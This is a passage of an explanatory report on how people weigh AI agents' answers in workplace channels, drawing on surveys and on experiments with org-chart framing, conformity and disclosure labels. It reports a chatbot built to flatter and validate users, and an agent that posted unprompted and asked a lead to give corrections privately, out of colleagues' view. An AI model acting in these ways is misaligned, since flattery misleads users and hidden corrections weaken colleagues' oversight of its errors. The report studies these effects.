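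This may not apply to advice, because liking a picture is different from finding an answer useful. If it does, then when a colleague pastes in an agent's answer, readers will tend to credit the colleague if the answer is good and blame a machine if it is bad. Over time they would underestimate how often the agent is right, and might start to ignore good answers that it posts under its own name.

### How often colleagues paste AI answers

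No survey has counted how many channel posts people paste from AI, but some have measured undisclosed AI use at work more generally. The largest is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. TechInformed reports that they surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees, 57% admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own, and 66% had relied on its output without checking it.

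These percentages probably refer to employees who use AI, not to all employees. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work, so if 57% of all employees hid their use, almost every user would be hiding it. If the 57% and 66% figures describe the same group, at least 23% of that group (57 + 66 − 100) must have done both things at some point, though not necessarily with the same piece of work.

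The share of people who said they had presented AI content as their own varies a lot between countries. It was 87% in China, according to KPMG (2025), and 43% in KPMG's results for New Zealand. It also isn't entirely clear what people were admitting to, because two sources describe the same Australian figure of 51% differently. KPMG says these people "presented AI-generated content as their own", while HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* says they were not transparent about using AI or avoided revealing it. The HCAMag description would cover someone who didn't mention using AI to tidy a paragraph, but KPMG's probably wouldn't.

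In a second survey, in September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about the AI work they receive. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't do much to advance the task. In the previous month, 40% of respondents had received some, and they estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. More than half (53%) admitted sending it at least some of the time.

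Most workslop passes between people who might share a channel. The Decoder reports that 40% came from coworkers, 18% went from staff up to managers and 16% went from managers down to staff. Respondents said each case took them almost two hours to deal with. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* reports that over half of employees saw senders as less creative, capable and trustworthy afterwards.

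But respondents had to judge for themselves whether an AI had produced the bad work. Most people can't reliably recognise AI text, and Dibia's reviewers show that some people blame AI for any thin writing, so the 15.4% probably includes a good deal of bad work by people. BetterUp also sells services to employers and benefits if the problem looks large. However, the survey can't count the posts that matter most here, the wrong answers that seemed normal to everyone who read them.

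### Not knowing whether anyone checked

A reader who sees a colleague's name on an answer usually wants to know whether that colleague checked it. Before language models, a detailed answer was some evidence that its author had thought about the problem, because writing three clear paragraphs about a database error took time and some knowledge of databases. Now a colleague can post the same three paragraphs after an hour of testing or after a few seconds of copying from a language model, so the detail is no longer evidence that anyone checked.

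*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 399 people. A note that AI had helped with a message didn't necessarily make readers think worse of the sender, but readers did treat the message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A pasted answer likewise gives readers less evidence of the sender's care, and without a note they may not realise this.

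To see how much time this wastes, suppose 100 answers appear under one colleague's name. The colleague checked half of them, and 90% of those are right. They pasted the other half without reading them properly, and 70% of those are right. As in the previous section, following a right answer saves ten minutes and following a wrong one wastes an hour.

| What readers do | Minutes saved | Minutes lost | Net result |
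|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all 100 answers | 800 | 1,200 | 400 minutes lost |
| Look everything up themselves | 0 | 0 | No gain or loss |
| Follow only the 50 checked answers | 450 | 300 | 150 minutes gained |

Readers who trust the name follow every answer and lose almost seven hours, while those who suspect every answer avoid that loss but also miss the benefit of the colleague's careful work. To do better than either group, readers need to know which answers the colleague checked, and they can't tell from the wording.

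Even perfectly accurate software for detecting AI text wouldn't solve this problem. It would flag a pasted AI answer that a colleague had tested line by line, and pass a wrong answer that a colleague had typed from memory. It would also treat two identical pasted answers the same way, even if only one had been tested.

Specific details can help a little. Someone who has run a command can say which version they used and what error they saw, and five of the 12 programmers in Kabir's study looked for tips that only an experienced person would know. But Kapadia and colleagues point out that language models can also write as if from experience, so such details are useful only if the reader can check them or has good reason to believe the colleague wrote them.

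The AI notice on the Meta post couldn't show whether anyone had checked the advice, either. The employee could have asked, but in a channel "did you check this?" can sound like an accusation, particularly when people also use "AI-generated" to mean badly written.

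## What changes when the agent is presented as a team member in front of everyone?

Some companies introduce an AI agent to staff much like a new colleague, with a name, a job title and sometimes a place on the organisation chart. This gives people a cue about how to treat the agent before they see any of its answers. Two studies from 2026 examined the effects. In one experiment, managers reviewed documents alone, believing that a tool, an AI employee or a person had written them. In the other study, researchers interviewed people whose teams had an agent in their own channels.

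### Three labels for the same documents

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. The respondents came from a professional expert network, so these shares may not hold for companies in general. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

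Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same about a human employee called Alex.

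The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors) with recall (the share of planted errors that the manager caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47, close to the study's average.

Managers also chose whether to ask for a further review by someone else. The researchers expected most people to say yes if nothing was at stake, so they also planned a second version of the question. Almost everyone did say yes to the first version. In the second, managers who asked for the review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves,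 their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

The table shows how the results changed when the introduction described an AI employee instead of an AI tool.

| Outcome | All managers | Companies without agents on the chart | Companies with agents on the chart | "AI tool" average in companies with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 | 0.44 |
| Planted errors caught (points) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 | 37% |
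| Asked for a further review, with a stake (points) | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 | 50% |
| Responsibility given to self (points) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 51 |
| Responsibility given to the AI (points) | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 19 |

Across all managers, the label had no clear effect on the main outcomes. In companies that already listed agents, F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44 (a drop of about 16%), and requests for a further review rose by 22 percentage points from 50% (a relative increase of about 44%). These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) says the version published on 1 July reports the same 16% drop.

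### Why an AI employee might get less checking

Wiles and colleagues explain the result through accountability. Managers who draft a budget with a tool feel responsible for it, as they would for a spreadsheet, so they check it. When they receive a budget from an employee, they are supervising someone else's work, and it seems natural to blame the author for mistakes. But a company can't discipline an AI employee or withhold its bonus, so managers may feel less responsible even though they are just as responsible in practice. After the Meta incident, for example, the company's spokesperson faulted the person who had followed the agent's advice.

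Managers' descriptions fit this account. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that when something goes wrong at one company with an agent called Kevin, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles told Dunham that someone who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake.

Managers didn't check documents less carefully when they came from Alex, the human employee in the experiment, and they gave themselves nearly as much responsibility for Alex's work as for the tool's. Supervising someone else's work therefore isn't enough to make managers careless, so something about an AI employee in particular must matter. Wiles suggests that managers assume their company wouldn't have assigned them a bad one.

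Another possibility is that some managers checked ALEX-3 less because its introduction suggested a track record. They read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool. Alex had also been there for six months, but the introduction called Alex a recent hire.

The AI employee label didn't make managers more confident when they signed off on the documents, even in companies with agents on the org chart. Managers in those companies missed more errors, apparently without trusting the work more. A survey of how much employees trust an agent could therefore fail to detect that they have stopped checking its work.

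### Is asking for another reviewer passing the buck?

Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, described the extra requests for review as "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. He argues that these requests create work for somebody else.

But many of the requests were sensible. The reward scheme favoured asking for help after catching fewer than half the errors, and managers in companies with agents caught only 37% on average even under the tool label. The draft's figures imply that the AI employee label made their decisions about whether to ask match their performance about 17 percentage points more often. They may not have judged their own performance any better, though, since asking more often would have been a good choice for nearly anyone in the study.

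By a rough calculation, the extra reviews could make up for the additional errors managers miss with the AI employee label. Suppose there are 100 planted errors and a second reviewer would catch 37% of whatever the first one missed. With the tool label, managers catch 37 errors and ask for a second review half the time, which adds about 12 on average, for a total of about 49. With the AI employee label, they catch only 30 but ask 72% of the time, which adds about 19 and again gives about 49. The company would pay for 44% more second reviews to catch the same number of errors.

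This works only if someone does the second review. An answer in a shared channel usually has no assigned reviewer, so if a reader leaves the checking to others, it may not get done.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

The main result comes from few people. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on the chart, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. The draft's standard errors imply that the label's effect on F1 was 0.01 to 0.16 worse in these companies than in the others (a 95% interval), and that its effect on requests for review differed by 8 to 42 points. The intervals for both shifts in responsibility include zero, so the evidence is weakest for the shifts that are supposed to explain the other effects.

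Researchers who look at enough outcomes and subgroups will find some differences by chance. With ten unrelated tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. It would help to know whether the researchers planned this comparison. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the characteristics that the researchers balanced across groups, and neither list includes organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the comparison was planned.

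There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. Error detection, requests for review and responsibility all changed as the accountability argument predicts, although these measures came from the same few people, so they aren't independent evidence. Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, whether they worked in technology and company size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern.

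They report no such check for seniority. In the subgroup, 43% were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% outside it. Less senior people may respond more strongly to the label, wherever they work. Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, so the experiment can't show that doing so would make their managers less careful.

### Why some accounts give 18%

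BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a short notice about a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee. The notice mentions more than 1,200 managers but no subgroup. It also reports that personal accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's rose by 8. In the March draft, those two figures are for the subgroup, so the 18% almost certainly is too.

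BCG doesn't explain how it calculated the 18%. That figure probably measures something slightly different from the 16%, which describes F1. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%, so a small change in the analysis could easily give 18%.

The larger problem is that the 18% decline appeared only in a subgroup of managers. IA Magazine's *Why AI Belongs on Your Org Chart, Not in Your Tech Stack* repeats the figure as if it applied to everyone who reviewed the AI employee's work, and Rogelberg also leaves out the subgroup. Across all the managers in the draft, the label reduced the number of errors caught by about 1%, which could easily be chance. Krass and Dunham both limit the effect to the subgroup, but they also suggest that managers checked the human's work most carefully, whereas the average scores for the human and the tool in the draft were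 practically identical.

### Google's Team Agent

Managers in the experiment reviewed documents alone and imagined their AI employee. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that real teams at Google used together. Team Agent had its own account and took part in chats, shared documents and bug reports. It could act without being asked, and its developers had told it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. Over five months, more than 20 teams used it and it posted over 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams in June and July 2026.

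Participants' opinions of the agent varied widely. One called it a "lifesaver" but didn't consider it a teammate, so people can find an agent useful without accepting the label. Another participant's team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. People who felt their team had chosen to experiment with the agent were more patient with its mistakes than people who felt it was imposed on them. Two teams could therefore give the same answer different weight depending on whether they felt they had chosen the agent.

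The agent sometimes found things that people had missed. A technical lead once asked it for a good design document, and it found one a colleague had posted a month earlier, which had got lost in the chat. The lead approved the document.

But the agent also treated every file in a team's folder as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions, and one participant complained that it talked about them "like it's the law of the land". This kind of error is hard for readers to catch. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources can help readers reject wrong answers, but a reader who opens a link to an abandoned plan will find that it supports the agent's answer. To catch the error, they would also need to know that the team had changed its mind, which a new employee probably wouldn't.

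Some people ignored the agent, including one participant who learned early on "not to trust it." Ignoring everything it posts saves time when it is wrong, but would also mean missing the lost design document. Another participant felt they had to watch the agent's every action, which protects against errors but takes up much of the time the agent is supposed to save.

The friendly persona could also make corrections harder to see. When an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team channel, it privately asked the lead to give such feedback offline. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot of the message with the group. But if people start correcting an agent in private, colleagues who read its original answer may never learn it was wrong.

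### When a reaction keeps people quiet

People in a chat often react to a message with an emoji to show that they have seen it or are dealing with it. Team Agent also used emoji reactions, and one participant found them hard to interpret. Another described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues stopped replying to requests for help because they assumed someone was handling them, when only the agent had reacted and it wasn't helping.

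Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people doing less because others could act instead. Suppose ten colleagues see a request for help and each independently has a 20% chance of answering. The chance that someone answers is about 89%. If a reaction from the agent cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that someone answers falls to about 40%. The person who asked will then probably get no help, even though each colleague made only a small and reasonable adjustment.

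The same could happen when the agent gives a wrong answer, since a reply makes a question look even more settled than an emoji does. A colleague who knows the right answer may not open the thread. Neither the experiment by Wiles and colleagues nor the interviews tested this, but in both, people felt less need to act because an AI colleague seemed to have taken something on.

### Letting an agent earn autonomy

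Several participants compared the agent to a junior employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well. One complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams had already set their own limits. One team gave the agent only low-stakes tasks in the team chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

Qadri and colleagues propose designing agents so that a team can at first limit what an agent does without being asked, then relax the limits as the agent proves reliable. In a shared channel, the agent might answer only when tagged for the first month, then post unprompted answers about one subject it has handled well. The proposal fits the finding by Oh and colleagues that people lost trust in an agent that acted without permission, even when its work was correct.

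However, a good record on easy tasks may not predict how well an agent handles hard ones. One participant noted that agents can be great at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that people rarely show. As a result, a team that compares an agent to a junior employee could mistakenly give it freedom in areas where nobody has tested it.

Teams may also relax the limits too soon. An agent that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 answers right in a row. To rule out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence, a team would need about 60 right answers in a row, and somebody would have to check all of them. A long run of right answers may persuade readers to stop checking just as the agent starts to post more freely. Qadri and colleagues didn't test their proposal, so its effect on how much weight people give to wrong answers is unknown.

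### What interviews cannot establish

The interviews provide evidence that these problems can occur in a real workplace, which a laboratory experiment can't do, but they don't show how common the problems are. The researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, so the share of participants who complained is a poor estimate of the share of users who would. The evidence for the bystander effect is one participant's account.

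Participants also reported what they remembered and believed. The researchers didn't measure how often the agent was right, how often people followed its answers, or whether fewer colleagues replied after it reacted to a message. One participant suspected that their team was using its chat less since the agent arrived, but the researchers didn't check this. Even if the chat did get quieter, a deadline or a change in the team might have been the reason.

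All the participants worked at one technology company whose staff are used to trying new AI systems, and they all used the same agent, which was particularly active and sociable. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations.

Qadri and colleagues suggest using chat logs in future research. A company could test for the bystander effect by letting the agent react to a random half of the help requests it would normally react to, then comparing how long people wait for a human reply in each half.

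### Does agreement make people follow the agent?

An audience could protect readers, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, but it could also lead them to follow the crowd. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people go along because they think the others are probably right, from normative conformity, where they do so to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. As one Team Agent user pointed out, an agent can't reject anyone. However, the colleague who introduced the agent might take criticism of it badly.

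In an experiment by Solomon Asch, participants went along with the rest of the group in 37% of trials on average when everyone else gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Studies that replaced the other people with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which people didn't clearly conform to the robots and another in which they did. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, note that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but that informational conformity becomes stronger when the task is uncertain. Someone who asks a question in a channel is usually uncertain about the answer.

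Tsuchiya and Baba also ran an online judge-advisor experiment with 348 people. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of the test cases, and made a final choice. Three AIs led to more accurate decisions than one, but five were no better than three. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

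Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs make different mistakes. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, their unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. The AIs in the experiment had learned from the same set of cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it appeared.

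Participants who saw AIs explain themselves in a more human-like way found the advice more useful in some tasks, but on average they didn't conform to it more. This suggests that a friendly tone alone may not make people follow an AI teammate's wrong answers. The study didn't test what happens when an employer gives the agent an official role.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people one at a time into a group chat with three AI agents. For some, all three agents opposed their opinion. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. A third group started with the same split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other. In discussions of factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. The effects were smaller and less consistent for questions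 about values.

People who saw the agents change sides ended up about 0.8 standard deviations more confident than people who saw a steady split. Lee and Lee think that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when nobody has added new information. Something similar could happen in a thread where colleagues gradually accept an agent's answer because they see others accepting it.

The experiment didn't measure whether people's accuracy changed, so it can't show overreliance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of a dissenter, because people in the split group had two agents on their side and less reason to change their minds. Some participants resisted the agents when they sounded repetitive or scripted. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) likewise found that several agents could shift people's opinions and make them feel pressure to agree with the majority.

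### What a colleague's silence is worth

In both the three-agent chat and the judge-advisor experiment, each participant faced the AIs without human colleagues. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares how groups and individuals used AI advice to judge the risk that defendants would reoffend. The groups made fairer decisions by one measure and were willing to give the AI more credit when their decisions were correct. In a later paper, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues note that groups don't always use AI help appropriately. Discussing advice as a group therefore doesn't guarantee that people will catch its errors.

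Most readers of a channel thread also never post, unlike members of a group that has to reach a decision together. Diffusion of responsibility can cancel out the benefit of a larger audience. If five readers each have a 20% chance of checking an answer, the chance that at least one checks it is about 67%. With 20 readers who each have a 5% chance, it is about 64%.

Readers may still take silence as approval. The experiments described here didn't measure how people interpret a colleague's silence or thumbs-up, but how much silence should count depends on how often colleagues correct wrong answers. Suppose an agent posts 100 answers, 80 of them right, and colleagues never object to a right answer. If they correct 12 of the 20 wrong ones, 88 answers go unchallenged, and 91% of those are right. If they correct only two, 98 go unchallenged and 82% of those are right. That is barely above the 80%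 for all the agent's answers, so silence is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

A thumbs-up on an agent's answer could mean that a colleague tested it, or only that they read it, liked it or wanted to thank the agent. It adds no evidence that the answer is right if colleagues give it to wrong answers as often as to right ones. A reply such as "I ran this on the test server and it worked" is much better evidence, because an honest colleague would rarely write it about an answer that had failed.

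## Do labels saying that AI wrote the answer change what readers do?

A disclosure label is a notice that AI wrote a message, sometimes with a warning that the message may be wrong. The post in the Meta incident had one, and an employee followed its bad advice anyway. That is only one case, but randomised trials with thousands of people have mostly had similar results. Labels can make readers think a little less of a message, but researchers have rarely found that labels make readers less likely to be influenced by it.

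### Doubt, checking and reliance

In their review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a label might change. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Checking means comparing the answer with another source, even if the reader misses the error. Reliance means the answer affects what the reader decides.

A reader can doubt an agent's advice about restarting a server and restart it anyway because a customer is waiting. Another might check the advice against a wiki page that is just as out of date. A third might dislike AI and ignore the advice without learning whether it was right.

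A label that only makes readers more doubtful may achieve little. Suppose 100 people read a wrong answer in a channel. Twenty doubt it, ten of those check it, and six find the mistake. If everyone else follows the answer, 94 people get it wrong. If a label doubles the number of doubters to 40, and they check as often and as well as before, 20 people check, 12 find the mistake, and 88 follow the answer. Now suppose the answer has no label but links to a reliable source, so that 18 of the original 20 doubters check the answer and 16 find the mistake. Then 84 people follow it. With these made-up numbers, making the answer easier to check prevents more mistakes than doubling the number of doubters.

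Researchers rarely measure all three steps. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. When a label has no effect on reliance, researchers often can't tell whether readers overlooked the label, felt some doubt but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. They don't combine the results into a single estimate, and only a few of the studies tested a general warning, so their conclusion depends on the quality of those few studies.

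### Plain notices that AI wrote the text

The simplest label only identifies the author as AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested such a label with 2,610 people. Each participant talked live with a chatbot about a real dispute they had been in, such as one about excluding someone. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. One group saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a control group saw none.

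The notice had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective they found it, how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. But people who talk to a chatbot probably already know what it is, so they may have learned nothing new from the notice. A label ought to matter more when readers would otherwise assume that a person wrote the text.

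In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the label made no significant difference. This held regardless of age, education, political party, experience with AI or knowledge of the policy. However, calling the AI an "expert" was flattering, and a plainer label might have had a different effect.

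*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 adults in Britain, so its results are easier to generalise than those from people who sign up for online studies. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, laid out like a BBC news page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

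| What people rated | Effect of the label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article (5-point scale) | −0.163 | 4.1% |
| Interest in the policy (4-point scale) | −0.096 | 3.2% |
| Support for the policy (5-point scale) | −0.022 (could be chance) | 0.6% |
| Concern about online misinformation (5-point scale) | −0.014 (could be chance) | 0.4% |

Readers found the article slightly less accurate when it was labelled, but they supported the policy just as much. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the article kept its influence, because everyone in the experiment read it, so nobody knows whether it had changed any minds at all. The trial by Gallegos and colleagues avoids this problem because it showed that its messages were persuasive.

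The small drop in perceived accuracy may also have shrunk since Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when 58% of people in the UK had heard of ChatGPT and 7% used it weekly. A random half of the participants read a short introduction to generative AI before reading the article. The reported effects imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and only about 0.08 among those who had. If a short introduction can remove most of the effect, daily use of AI at work might do the same.

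None of these trials planted factual errors in the text, so they can't show how labels affect the number of wrong answers people follow. A label that appears on all of an agent's posts, right or wrong, only lets readers distinguish the agent's answers from those of colleagues. That helps them judge accuracy if the agent is right 70% of the time and colleagues 90%, but not if both are right equally often.

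### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many labels also tell the reader that the system is fallible. One of the most familiar is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this wording with 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the one they had rejected, and could then change their answer. One group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

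Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. So few students switched that the estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut switching from 15.3% to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the warning had little room to lower the students' reliance on ChatGPT, which was already low. They report an average weight of advice of 0.15, half the 0.30 they take from earlier experiments. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so the weight was 1 for those who switched and 0 for those who didn't, and the 0.15 is the share who switched. Comparing that share with an average that includes numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way toward the advice, doesn't show much. The researchers also wrote each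 case to fit both diagnoses, which makes it hard to say how much weight the advice deserved.

Their explanation may still be right, and it limits how far the trial's results apply to a workplace channel. The students had all committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and they kept it about 85% of the time. People who ask in a channel often have no first answer, so they rely more on the advice, and a warning could reduce that reliance by more.

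The warning may have affected what students thought. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned group. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The experiment on disputes also tested two stronger warnings. One added to the plain notice that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The other also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table shows each group's difference from the group with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the last two columns.

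| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Trust in its performance | Would use it again | Belief of having been in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Notice and flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
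| Notice, flattery warning and harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both stronger warnings lowered trust slightly. With the largest drop, 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than one who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable change in how right people thought they had been or in their willingness to make amends. They conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

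The study supports a more cautious version of that conclusion. Before it began, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and planned to say a warning had no meaningful effect only if the interval ruled out an improvement that large. For people's belief that they had been in the right, the intervals for both stronger warnings include drops of about 0.2, so those results are inconclusive by the study's rule. The estimated drops (0.08 and 0.09) are also close to the drop in performance trust (0.11), which counts as a real effect. The warnings may have weakened the chatbot's influence too slightly for even this large study to detect.

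Other researchers have reported similar failures. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels didn't stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. They also cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who tested a short lesson in AI literacy instead of a label and found that it didn't reduce people's overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. A brief training session on AI errors may therefore not protect a company's staff.

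Warnings seem to work better when they show readers where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false stories. Each of those labels applies to a claim that somebody has already examined, so it gives readers information that a standard footer doesn't. For an agent in a channel, the equivalent might be "This agent often gives out-of-date answers about travel expenses". Somebody would have to identify that problem and keep the notice up to date.

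### How readers can doubt a message and still follow it

Readers may be acting rationally when a label doesn't change what they do. Following an answer is usually a yes-or-no decision, and the label may not lower their confidence enough to change it. Under the earlier assumptions, following an answer is worthwhile if it has more than about an 86% chance of being right. A reader who is 97% sure of an answer might see the label and become 92% sure. Their doubt would more than double, from 3% to 8%, but they should still follow the answer. A label would change the behaviour only of readers who were already close to the 86% threshold.

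This can't be the whole explanation, because both Gallegos and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues measured degrees of influence, so even a small change could have shown up. People may also judge an argument separately from its author. To invent an example, readers can weigh the claim that paying student athletes would reduce injuries from overwork, whoever wrote it. If so, labels might matter more for bare facts. When an agent posts only a port number, readers have nothing to judge except the source. The trials didn't compare arguments with bare facts.

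Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that warnings change what people think of a system when they reflect on it, while flattery works through feelings. In their experiment, participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. The paper also cites earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. This explanation suits a conversation about a personal dispute better than an answer about a database, although agents with a friendly persona may fall in between.

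People may also accept that a warning is true but assume it applies to others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. An engineer who reads "AI can make mistakes" may think of colleagues who would fall for one. Finally, a warning could make readers feel that they understand how the system works, which might make them more comfortable relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other.

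Readers may also follow an agent they doubt because they have nothing better to act on, such as when the only person who knows the billing system is on holiday.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

A label on a post from an agent's own account harms nobody's reputation, but a colleague who admits to pasting in the agent's answer may be trusted less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied this kind of disclosure by supervisors, subordinates, professors and others, for work ranging from messages and data analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who were honest about using AI consistently lost trust.

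Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust by about the same amount whether people disclosed it voluntarily or because a rule required it. The reduction was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

That last finding gives people a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in a person by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 20. Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Most readers can barely tell AI text from human text, and even a colleague who correctly suspects AI use may have no proof. Someone who cares only about their reputation will often stay quiet, so readers won't learn that AI wrote the answer.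 People who disclose are then trusted less than colleagues who used the same tool and didn't mention it.

Requiring everyone to disclose AI use wouldn't remove the trust penalty, but it could stop colleagues who stay silent from gaining an advantage if the company could enforce the rule. To enforce it reliably, the company would need to know which posts came from AI, which is what disclosure is supposed to reveal. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

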